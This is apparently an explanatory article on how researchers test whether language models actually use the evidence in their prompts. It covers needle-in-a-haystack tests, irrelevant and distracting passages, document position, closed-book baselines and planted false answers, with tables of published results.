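# Do language models use the evidence in their prompts? Tests that vary noise, position and layout

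## What does it mean for a model to use the evidence in its prompt?

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. The prompt often contains much more than a question, such as search results, a contract, a long chat or the files of a software project. People include this material because they want an answer based on it. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the answer is based on that material, and researchers have built a set of related tests to find out.

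Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, set the pattern for many of them. They took questions that people had typed into Google and gave a model each question together with a stack of short Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer. In their sample prompt the question is who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Above it stand passages from articles such as "Scientist", "Norwegian Americans" and "Maria Goeppert Mayer", and among them one from "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", which has the answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. An instruction at the top tells the model to use only the search results provided and warns that some may be irrelevant. The printed sample has five passages, but the experiments used ten or more, so suppose there are ten. Four things can happen:

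- The model takes the answer from the passage on Nobel laureates and writes "Röntgen".
- The model writes "Röntgen" because the fact occurred many times in its training text. The ten passages made no difference.
- The model writes "Maria Goeppert Mayer", the name of a physicist who did win the prize, but in 1963.
- The model replies that the search results do not contain the answer, although they do.

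*Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, includes a refusal of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the chat history gave no dates for these events, although both dates were in the prompt.

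Such tests usually measure accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model's output contains any of the accepted answers. By that rule, "Röntgen" is correct whether it came from the passage or from memory. A model that did not use the passages could therefore do well on a set of famous facts, and its score would look like skill at reading.

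Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, adds that even a citation does not prove that a model used the evidence, since it can cite the right passage without using it to produce the answer. Some tests, including the one in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), still require citations because an answer alone shows even less. More commonly, researchers ask the question again with no documents in the prompt and compare this closed-book answer with the one given with the documents.

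So "use" here refers to a model's behaviour. Xia defines evidence utilization as the ability to turn the evidence available in the prompt into the correct final answer, and measures it by changing only the available evidence and seeing how the score changes. This measurement can't show for certain how the model computed any single answer.

### What the prompt contains

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, Liu and colleagues count about 15 tokens in the question alone, 156 in the question with the one useful passage, and 1,476 in the ten-document prompt.

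The context window limits how much evidence a model can use at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The page compares it to a working memory, distinct from the large body of text used in training. The current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 for that model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. The ten-document prompt would fill roughly four of those pages, so lack of room would not explain a missed answer.

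Most current language models are transformers, which connect the tokens of a prompt through attention. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens before it and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. The model can therefore use any earlier token in principle, but the sentence with the answer may get little weight.

The ten-document prompt imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a widely used method in which a search program finds documents that seem to match the question and puts them into the prompt. Search programs return near misses along with the right document, and sometimes they return only near misses.

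Here, evidence means text in the prompt that is enough to answer the question, either alone or together with other pieces. The gold document is the one supplied document that contains the answer. In the gold-only condition, which Liu and colleagues call the oracle setting, the prompt contains only the question and the gold evidence. This shows what the model can do when it has nothing to search through. Noise is any other text in the prompt that does not help answer the question.

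Noise varies in strength. A random document has no relation to the question, such as a passage on medieval bridges in the Nobel prompt. A distractor resembles an answer but isn't a correct one. Chroma wrote a set of distractors by hand for a question about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week. The distractors gave the best tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator had once thought was the best, "but not anymore". Each is wrong by a single detail, so a model that relies on shared words has little basis for rejecting it.

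Liu and colleagues ran each question through a search program and kept, as distractors, the highest-ranking Wikipedia passages that contained none of the accepted answers. This is closer to what a RAG system delivers, but a passage labeled a distractor can still support a reasonable answer. For the question of which football team Robert Griffin III plays for, the accepted answer was that he was a free agent, but the copy of Wikipedia used in the test listed him as a Baltimore Ravens player. A model that answers "the Ravens" from such a passage scores zero even though it read the passage correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on a subset of questions without this kind of ambiguity.

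### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known test of long prompts is simpler than the Nobel question. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long filler text, the haystack, and asks the model about that sentence. The tester then repeats this with longer texts and with the needle at other depths. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the test to two versions. Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key among repeated lines about green grass and a blue sky. Greg Kamradt hid a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

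Current models pass this test almost without error. *HISA* (2026) shows near-perfect retrieval by DeepSeek-V3.2 at all the lengths and depths it covers. Even on a harder OpenAI test with eight needles, the programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with prompts of between half a million and a million tokens.

Such models do not necessarily use evidence well in general, because the test only requires them to find a repeated phrase and copy what follows it. In the version that *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) prints, the prompt ends with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", and the needle begins with the same nine words. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls this forward retrieval, because the answer directly follows the words that one would search for, and argues that this makes the search easier.

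*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measures how much wording the question and the needle share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap is 0.905 in the standard test and 0.069 in the paper's own test, NoLiMa. In NoLiMa, the needle might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Nothing in the question matches the needle word for word, so the model has to link the opera house to the city itself.

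The needle also stands out from its surroundings. Kamradt's haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, where a sentence about sandwiches is out of place. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives this as a reason the needle is easy to retrieve, and questions whether such an artificial task can represent real ones. The basic version has no distractors, such as a sentence recommending a different way to spend the day in San Francisco.

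Some versions fix one weakness and keep the others. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a passphrase of five random characters as its needle, so a model can't answer from memory, but the task is still pure lookup. A model that fails such a test has a serious problem with long prompts, while passing shows only that it can find a matching string. That is a small part of what the Nobel question requires when nine other passages on scientists and prizes surround the right one.

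### Noise, position and layout

A harder test has to vary something other than the depth of one conspicuous sentence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write a prompt as

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, s_{\pi(2)}, \ldots, s_{\pi(K)})$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the documents (here $K$ is ten), $\pi$ is the order in which they stand, and $\phi$ is the rule that turns everything into a single string, with its instruction, its numbering and a place for the question. Li and colleagues need the formula only to talk about order. But a tester can vary its other parts too, and the three axes of this field correspond roughly to the documents, their order and the rule.

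Noise tests vary the other text in the prompt. The tester keeps the question, the gold document and its position the same, and changes the other nine passages. These might be distractors in one version, and random documents or pieces of unrelated chat history in others. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) includes unrelated chat history among its types of noise.

Test results are harder to interpret when the tester changes the amount of noise as well as the kind. In Liu and colleagues' tests, going from ten documents to twenty lengthens the prompt from 1,476 tokens to 2,946. Any drop in accuracy could then come from the added distractors or from the added length, which may be harmful in itself. The gold document's relative position also shifts, since the fifth document is near the middle of ten but only a quarter of the way through twenty. A tester can keep length constant by, for instance, replacing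 a distractor with a random passage of the same size.

Position tests vary where the gold document appears in the prompt. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) make ten prompts from every question, placing the gold document in each of the ten positions in turn. The question, the nine distractors and the token budget stay the same. Where the evidence is a block of text in a longer prompt, filler can keep the total length constant as the evidence moves. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) uses this kind of padding when it moves the evidence for a claim from the start of the prompt to the end. Control over position is slightly imperfect because some distractors have to shift when the gold document moves, so Behera and colleagues also shuffled the distractors as a separate check.

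Layout is the wider arrangement of the prompt. The same ten documents can come after the question, before it, or between two copies of it. They can have titles and numbers or run together as plain text. If the answer requires two documents, they can be next to each other or at opposite ends of the prompt. The question's position could plausibly affect the answer because, in most current models, a token can attend only to tokens before it, so when the question comes last, the model processes all ten documents before the question appears.

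A layout test should keep the wording of the documents fixed and, if possible, the position of the gold document. Clean comparisons are rarer for layout than for position. Moving the question to the top also changes its distance from every document, and repeating it makes the prompt slightly longer. Behera and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt variants change several properties at once.

### What the answer should depend on

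All these tests measure a model against the same ideal. The answer should depend on the content of the evidence, and it should stay the same under any change that leaves that content intact. For the order of documents, Li and colleagues state this as a condition on total scores. Write $T(\pi)$ for the points that a model collects over a whole set of questions when the documents stand in order $\pi$, with one point for each exact match, say. If $\pi'$ is a different order of the same documents, the condition is

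$$T(\pi) \approx T(\pi')$$

The total score should be about the same in either order. If moving the gold document changes the score noticeably, the model has position bias.

The condition is weaker than it may seem because it concerns only totals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the gold document in first place, and 60 right with it in fifth place. The two sets of 60 may share as few as 20 questions, in which case the move changed 40 answers from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Detecting these changes requires comparing the answers question by question.

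A model that ignores the documents and answers every question from memory also satisfies the condition, because reshuffling the documents won't change its answers. The other half of the ideal, that the answer follows the content, therefore needs a separate test, and the direct way to test it is to change the content. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does this with prompts that state a false capital for a country and then ask for the capital.

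Whether a model should repeat the false capital is debatable and seems to depend on the task. If the model is instructed to use only the search results provided, its answer should follow the text. Without that instruction, a model that still gives the true capital arguably helps the user, even though by this measure it has not used its evidence.

Invariance to order is also a sensible demand only where the order carries no information. Ten encyclopedia passages mean the same in any order, but if a user gives one address early in a chat and another later, swapping the two messages changes the correct answer. Search results fall somewhere between these cases. Search engines list the best match first, so a model might reasonably give the top results more weight. For that reason, Liu and colleagues also ran a version of their test in which they shuffled the distractors and added an instruction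 stating that the results were in random order.

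## How can a test separate evidence use from what the model already knew?

To tell whether the model got "Röntgen" from the passage or from memory, researchers either remove the evidence from the prompt or change it to support a different answer. Both methods require knowing what the model would have answered without any documents, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

### Four versions of the same question

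Xia puts every question to the model four times. The closed-book prompt contains only the question. The full-context prompt adds the whole stack of passages, with gold documents and distractors together. The retrieved prompt instead adds three short chunks that a simple word-matching search program picks from that stack, as a RAG system might. The gold-only prompt adds just the gold documents. The model, its settings and the scoring rule stay the same, so a change in the score has to come from the change in the documents.

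The closed-book and gold-only scores then serve as the two ends of a scale. If $S_{\text{no}}$ is the closed-book score, $S_{\text{gold}}$ the gold-only score and $S_c$ the score in the condition of interest (full context, say), Xia's ratio is

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

The numerator is what the documents added to the score. The denominator is what the evidence added when the model didn't have to find it. A ratio of 1 means the full prompt raised the score as much as the isolated evidence did, and a ratio of 0 means the documents didn't raise it at all.

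Suppose models A and B both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.90 with the gold evidence alone. By ordinary accuracy they are equal. But A scores 0.10 closed-book and B scores 0.50, so

$$R_A = \frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.625 \qquad R_B = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.25$$

With the evidence, model A could have answered 80 more of the 100 questions correctly, and it answered 50 more. Model B could have answered 40 more and answered 10 more. B knew more to begin with but used its documents much less effectively.

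Subtracting the closed-book score is not enough by itself. In Xia's example, two systems both gain 0.30 from their documents and would look alike without the gold-only condition. Given only the gold evidence, one would have gained 0.40 and the other 0.80, so they recover 0.75 and 0.375 of the possible gain.

This reading of the ratio assumes that adding the documents doesn't make the model miss any questions it got right without them. Model B's net gain of 10 could be 10 new correct answers and none lost, or 30 new ones and 20 lost. The ratio is 0.25 in both cases, but in the second the model uses its documents far more and is far easier to mislead.

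The ratio is unusable when the gold evidence doesn't help, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Xia computes the ratio for small groups of similar questions, discards the groups where this happens, and averages the rest. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of three models. The discarded groups all consisted of comparison questions, on which the models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 closed-book. A question about which of two people was born first names both possible answers, so a guess will often be right. The average ratio therefore describes only the groups where the gold evidence helps, and Xia reports the plain scores for all questions next to it.

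The ratio can also exceed 1, because a model can score higher with the retrieved chunks than with the gold evidence alone. The passages marked as gold may leave out something helpful, such as a neighbouring sentence or another name for the same person. On a set of artificial questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B averaged zero closed-book, 0.909 with the gold evidence alone and 0.981 with the retrieved chunks, which gives a ratio of 1.079. A negative ratio means that the model scored lower with the documents than without them. For the averages, Xia sets values above 1 to 1 and negative values to 0, which makes the result easier to read but hides both effects.

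The table gives Xia's results for three models on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the accepted one, from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Retrieved | Full context | Gold only | Ratio, retrieved | Ratio, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.590 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.639 | 0.906 |
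| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.795 | 0.557 | 0.787 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.561 | 0.668 | 0.791 | 0.536 | 0.719 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.186 | 0.378 | 0.549 | 0.774 | 0.381 | 0.610 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.274 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.367 | 0.534 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Gemma3-12B | 0.314 | 0.395 | 0.537 | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.369 |

On HotpotQA, the closed-book scores are between a third and almost half of the full-context scores, so models can get a good part of their full-context score without the documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-14B and Google's Gemma3-12B score almost the same with the full context, at 0.549 and 0.537. But Gemma has a much higher closed-book score, and its ratio is 0.369 against Qwen's 0.610. This is a real example of the case of models A and B. The exact values deserve some caution, because applying the formula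 directly to Gemma's scores in the table gives 0.48. The published figure is lower because Xia averages over groups.

All three models did better with the full context than with the retrieved chunks, probably more because of the search program than the models. If a question needs two facts and the program retrieves only one, the model lacks some of the evidence it needs. When Xia used better search methods and 16 chunks, the retrieved ratio for Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA rose from 0.639 to as much as 0.762, still below 0.906. A low ratio with retrieved chunks can therefore come from poor searching or poor reading, while the full context certainly contains the evidence.

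The order reversed on the artificial questions. The three models recovered only 52 to 58% of the possible gain when given the full context, but 84 to 98% or more when given the retrieved chunks. Xia links this gap to the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence in it. Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B showed the same reversal between artificial and multi-hop questions. Xia did not test large commercial models.

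### How much does a closed-book answer reveal?

A wrong closed-book answer does not prove that the fact was missing from the model's training data. Outsiders can't check this for most models, because the developers don't publish the data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on a public collection of about 97 million web documents. They searched the collection for the answers to two standard sets of questions: Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and SQuAD, which people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

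For each question, a search program returned the 100 documents that matched best. Gu and colleagues kept the documents that contained the accepted answer word for word. Many such matches are coincidences. For example, the accepted answer to a question about the subject of a Justin Bieber song is Rihanna, and one matching document mentioned her only as someone who had worked with Icelandic artists. So they gave the text around each match to another language model, Qwen3-8B, which judged whether it answered the question. They call a question "supported" if at least one document passed this check, as happened for 66.2% of the questions in Natural Questions and 70.9% of those in SQuAD.

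To check the labels, they asked a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the unsupported questions closed-book. It got 0.8% right on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% on the supported questions. This suggests that the labels are mostly right, although a search that stops at 100 documents will miss some answers.

The model answered only 19.6% of those questions correctly, although its training data contained the answer to every one. The best of the eight nanochat models that Gu and colleagues tested got only 25%. In the larger models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five.

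A fact that the model can't recall unaided might still help it understand a passage. To test this, Gu and colleagues supplied the original SQuAD passage, which contains the answer whether or not the training data did. The 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 67.2% of the supported questions and 55.4% of the unsupported ones. They conclude that what a model has learned and what it reads complement each other. If they are right, some of the gain that Xia's ratio attributes to the documents comes from facts the model has partly learned but can't recall in the closed-book test.

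Answer length may also explain part of this gap. A short name is easier than a long phrase to find word for word on a web page, and easier for a model to reproduce exactly, so sorting questions by exact matches may put the easier ones in the supported group. When Gu and colleagues let a language model judge the answers instead of requiring an exact match, the gap for the same model shrank from 11.8 points to 4.8. The gap remained positive for every model except one of the very smallest, so the effect is probably real but modest.

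The closed-book score can also overstate what memory contributes when the prompt contains documents. On the supported Natural Questions, the nanochat model scored 22.6% with no passage and 19.4% with a single distractor passage and no evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a far larger effect from Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose six models disregarded a known answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even if it was irrelevant. Memory's contribution evidently changes when text is added to the prompt, but subtracting the closed-book score treats it as fixed.

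A single closed-book answer also does not always reliably show what the model knows. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), contradictory versions of a fact in the training data can make a model uncertain and unstable, so a single correct answer may be luck.

### Planting a false answer

Xia accepts that the four conditions can't show that a particular passage caused a particular answer, and lists replacing the passage with a counterfactual one as one way to get closer to showing this. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) do something very similar in *RAG-Stress*. They illustrate their method with a fictional question about which city the Aster Institute was founded in. The correct answer is Northbridge.

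Researchers first ask the model each question without any documents. Only the questions it answers correctly count towards the main result, so a model doesn't lose points for facts it never knew. They then take a passage that supports the correct answer and edit the one statement that contains it, for example by changing the city where an institute began to Southbridge. The replacement is always the same type of answer as the original, and the rest of the passage stays the same.

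The model then gets the documents with one of two instructions. The strict instruction is to use the documents "as the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one lets the model use the documents but tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". Zhou and colleagues also move the edited statement within its passage. The example passage has two background sentences, about the institute's first building and its original program, and the statement about the city comes before, between or after them. The other documents stay in place. The two instructions and three positions make six combinations, each of which also has a clean version with the true answer, so every question has twelve prompts.

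The misleading rate is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book for which the model switches to the planted answer. If $K$ is the set of questions that the model answered correctly closed-book, then

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } K \text{ that now get the planted answer}}{\text{number of questions in } K}$$

A model that knew the answers to 80 of 100 questions and switched to the planted answer on 20 of those 80 has a misleading rate of 25%, whatever it did on the other 20 questions. Answers that contain both cities, refusals and other wrong answers don't count. Since $K$ differs from model to model, two models may have the same rate on quite different questions.

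Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems on questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA. The strict instruction gave a higher misleading rate than the soft one in every comparison, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points depending on the question set. For instance, when the planted answer was at the beginning of a TriviaQA passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched to it on 20.4% of questions under the strict instruction and 7.9% under the soft one. With clean passages, the choice of instruction barely changed average accuracy on TriviaQA, so the strict instruction does harm only when a document is wrong.

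The direction of this result is unsurprising given the wording of the two instructions. Its size seems fairly robust. Two rewordings of the instructions, tried on two models, left gaps between 7.8 and 11.6 points. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88.1% were fluent, supported the planted answer and had no other defect. The gap was slightly wider when only these passages were counted. In a separate run with 500 TriviaQA questions and two small models, the planted answer appeared at most 0.3% of the time when the passages were clean, so the edit does produce the switch.

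That separate run also shows that the absolute rates mean little. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B averaged a misleading rate of about 38% under the strict instruction and 26% under the soft one. In the run with 500 questions, the same model reached 64.5% and 50.5% on questions from the same source. Both rates rose by about 25 points, while the gap between the instructions grew only from 12 points to 14. For this run, Zhou and colleagues compressed the models and made sure that no passage in the edited prompts still contained the true answer. Either change could explain the higher rates.

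The position of the planted answer within its passage also affected the misleading rate. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, the average rate was 37.0% with the answer at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The averages followed the same order on the other two sets and under the soft instruction, but not every system did. GPT-5.6 had its lowest strict rate on TriviaQA with the answer at the end.

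Zhou and colleagues then compared the positions question by question, using 300 questions for each of two models. Under the strict instruction, a false statement at the end of the passage misled the models more than one in the middle, by 10.9 and 9.6 points, and more than one at the beginning, by about 7 points in both models. The difference between beginning and middle was too small to separate from chance, as were all the differences under the soft instruction. The only firm result is therefore that a false statement misleads more at the end of the passage when the model is told to trust the documents.

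### Following the evidence and being right

A high misleading rate does not necessarily indicate failure, because under the strict instruction a model that answers "Southbridge" has done what its user asked. The rate can be high because the model follows the evidence it was given. A model can also get a low rate by neglecting its documents, and it would score zero if it ignored them altogether.

Other researchers score the same behaviour the opposite way. *FIDES* (2026) counts a model as faithful if it repeats the edited passage and as failing if it goes back to the fact it memorized. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses both conventions, depending on whether the user asks for the truth or for the answer in the supplied text. Whether a high rate of document-following is good or bad therefore depends on the instruction.

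How often a model follows the evidence in its prompt can depend mostly on the instruction. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before a question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When instructed to use only the document, the five models followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time. When instructed to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the same sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The model at 71% did not do as asked, so a high rate under this instruction is a fault.

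With no instruction about whether to trust the lone sentence, most of the models followed it almost always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 99.1% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on 98.4%. If the model had stated its own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures dropped to 85.1% and 84.0%. Zhou and colleagues found much lower rates, with none of the seven commercial systems exceeding 33% on TriviaQA, even under the strict instruction. The two studies tested different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not restrict the questions to those that a model could answer closed-book. But four of the five models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most famous facts, so gaps in the models' knowledge can't explain much of the difference.

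A better explanation may be the form of the false evidence. Jeripity Venkata uses it to reconcile two older results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in an existing passage, and their models kept to their memorized answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent new passages written to fit the false answer, and their models followed these about 96% of the time. After a swap, the other details in the passage still fit the original name, so the passage contains some evidence against the new one. *RAG-Stress* relies on such swaps, while a bare sentence about a film director has no other details that could conflict with a false name.

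Whether more obedience is worth having also depends on its benefits. The run with 500 questions included those that the models had got wrong closed-book, this time with clean passages that could correct them. If the strict instruction simply made a model read more carefully, the model should have corrected more of these errors, but neither model measurably improved. Llama-3-8B corrected 72.4% of them under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one, and Qwen3-8B corrected 72.9% and 73.0%. Meanwhile, with false documents, the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 9.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

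Another way is to ask questions whose correct answers depend on the document in the prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used questions about particular scientific papers and edited the papers to support different answers. If the question is which data set a paper used, the correct answer is whatever the paper in the prompt says, so following the evidence is nearly the same as being right. They measured what they call evidence bypass, which is the share of questions answered correctly from the original paper for which the model gives the same answer after the edit. A low misleading rate can conceal this neglect of the evidence.

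Xu and colleagues tested a small model before and after distillation, a kind of training in which a large model guides a small one, here by scoring the small model's own attempts. The small model's accuracy on papers about language technology rose from 49.0% to 52.4%. On the edited papers, its accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.2% and bypass rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. Bypass rose by about 5 points on the questions where the untrained model's closed-book leaning towards the original answer was weakest, and by about 20 points where it was strongest. When the evidence was deleted, the trained model declined to answer in 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0% before training.

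Each bypass figure covers only the questions the model got right at that stage, so the two figures are based on slightly different sets of questions. The fall in accuracy on the edited papers doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion. The training would have looked successful if only ordinary accuracy had been measured.

### What the answers can't show about the computation

All these tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they can show that an edit changed an answer, but not which of several possible internal processes produced the change. Zhou and colleagues stress that a model that switches to the planted answer has not necessarily lost the true one. In one of their examples, given the same edited passage, Llama-3-8B gives the planted answer under the strict instruction and the true answer under the soft one. They also decline to conclude from the higher rates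 at the end of a passage that the model pays more attention there.

Xia sorted wrong answers by the stage at which the model went wrong, using rules that compared the passages the model cited with its answer. If the model cited the wrong passages, it had presumably not found the evidence. If it cited the right ones, it had presumably failed to combine them or to turn them into an answer. Two people labeled 300 of these failures by hand. They agreed on 213, and their final labels matched the automatic ones on only 154. Xia therefore uses the labels only to describe broad patterns.

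It is also hard to separate evidence use from memory by looking inside the model. Researchers have found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each compute their own set of attention weights, that seem to promote either the supplied text or the memorized fact. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later experiments in which such heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between text and memory changed slightly. Identifying a head's role in one prompt therefore does not show how the model reached its answer to a different question.

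## Which kinds of irrelevant text lower accuracy, and by how much?

The planted-answer tests replace the evidence with something false. A noise test leaves the evidence in the prompt and adds other text, so the correct answer is still there to find. How far accuracy then falls depends largely on how closely the added text resembles an answer. For the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the noise could be, from least to most similar:

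- a random document, such as the passage on medieval bridges;
- unrelated chat history, such as an earlier request to translate a recipe, which also has nothing to do with the question but contains requests of its own that the model may respond to by mistake;
- an on-topic passage without the answer, such as one on how the Nobel committee chooses its winners;
- a near-copy of the evidence with one detail changed, such as a sentence saying that Jacobus van 't Hoff got the first Nobel Prize in chemistry.

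That last sentence is true and doesn't conflict with the evidence. A sentence that gave van 't Hoff the first prize in physics would be just as close a copy, but it would contradict the evidence, and the model would have to choose between the two. Noise tests often mix these cases, although only the first strictly tests whether a model ignores irrelevant text.

Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and found that the language models of the time were easily distracted. *Lost in the Noise* includes a later, similar example, a simple problem about a cat and a dog that also mentions a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. Newer studies test which kinds of noise do the most harm.

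### A score for a single passage

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score each irrelevant passage separately. They give a model the question and that one passage, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the distracting effect is

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the score takes little computation. The tester subtracts the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" from 1.

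One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). They had another model write two irrelevant passages. The first says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second lists films that used other songs by the same singer, Willie Nelson. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gave "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.032 after the first passage, for a distracting effect of 0.968, and 0.977 after the second, for an effect of 0.023. The first passage doesn't present the wrong film as the answer. But when Falcon-3-3B, another small model, was given the correct passage followed by the first irrelevant one, it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the second irrelevant passage was used instead.

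Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts harm when the gold passage is also in the prompt. For questions from Natural Questions, they paired the gold passage with either a hard passage, which scored above 0.8, or a weak one, which scored below 0.2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone, and how many percentage points each model lost when the second passage was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

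| Model | Correct with gold only (%) | Points lost, weak passage | Points lost, hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single weak passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a single hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The second range applies to the worst passages, not to typical noise, because a passage counts as hard only if a model has already given an answer based on it.

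The scores also suggest that a passage is more distracting when it names a possible answer than when it only shares the question's subject. Among the passages written by a model, the most distracting on average were those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the pyramids "may have been built" in a certain way. The least distracting were those that only discussed a related topic.

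A genuine passage can do the same. One question is when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). An encyclopedia passage gives September 29, 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by a different company began airing there. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the prompt also contained the correct passage. Search programs tend to rank such passages highly.

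A model may ignore the instruction to abstain and answer from memory, which the score counts as distraction even if the answer is right. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so they use the score only to rank passages for the same question. The score is also unreliable for models that often ignore the instruction. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so its high scores are weak evidence that the passages were distracting.

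They also conclude that the distracting effect depends mainly on the passage rather than the model, because different models rank passages in a similar order. The scores themselves agree much less. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.043 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B. A passage on early airbag patents scored 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0 for the 7B version of the same model. A cutoff such as 0.8 will therefore select different passages for different models.

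### On-topic and random documents of the same length

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary on-topic documents with random ones, using 270 questions about long documents such as research papers, manuals and financial reports. Each question came with its source document, either alone or alongside two or four others that were all on the same topic or all random. Software and a human reader screened out on-topic documents that contained the answer.

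The random documents were the on-topic documents from other questions, so both groups had the same origin and nearly the same length (medians of 84 and 86 pages with two extra documents). The source document was also in the same position for every model. Any gap between the groups should therefore come mainly from the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Source alone | Two random | Two on-topic | Four random | Four on-topic |
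|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

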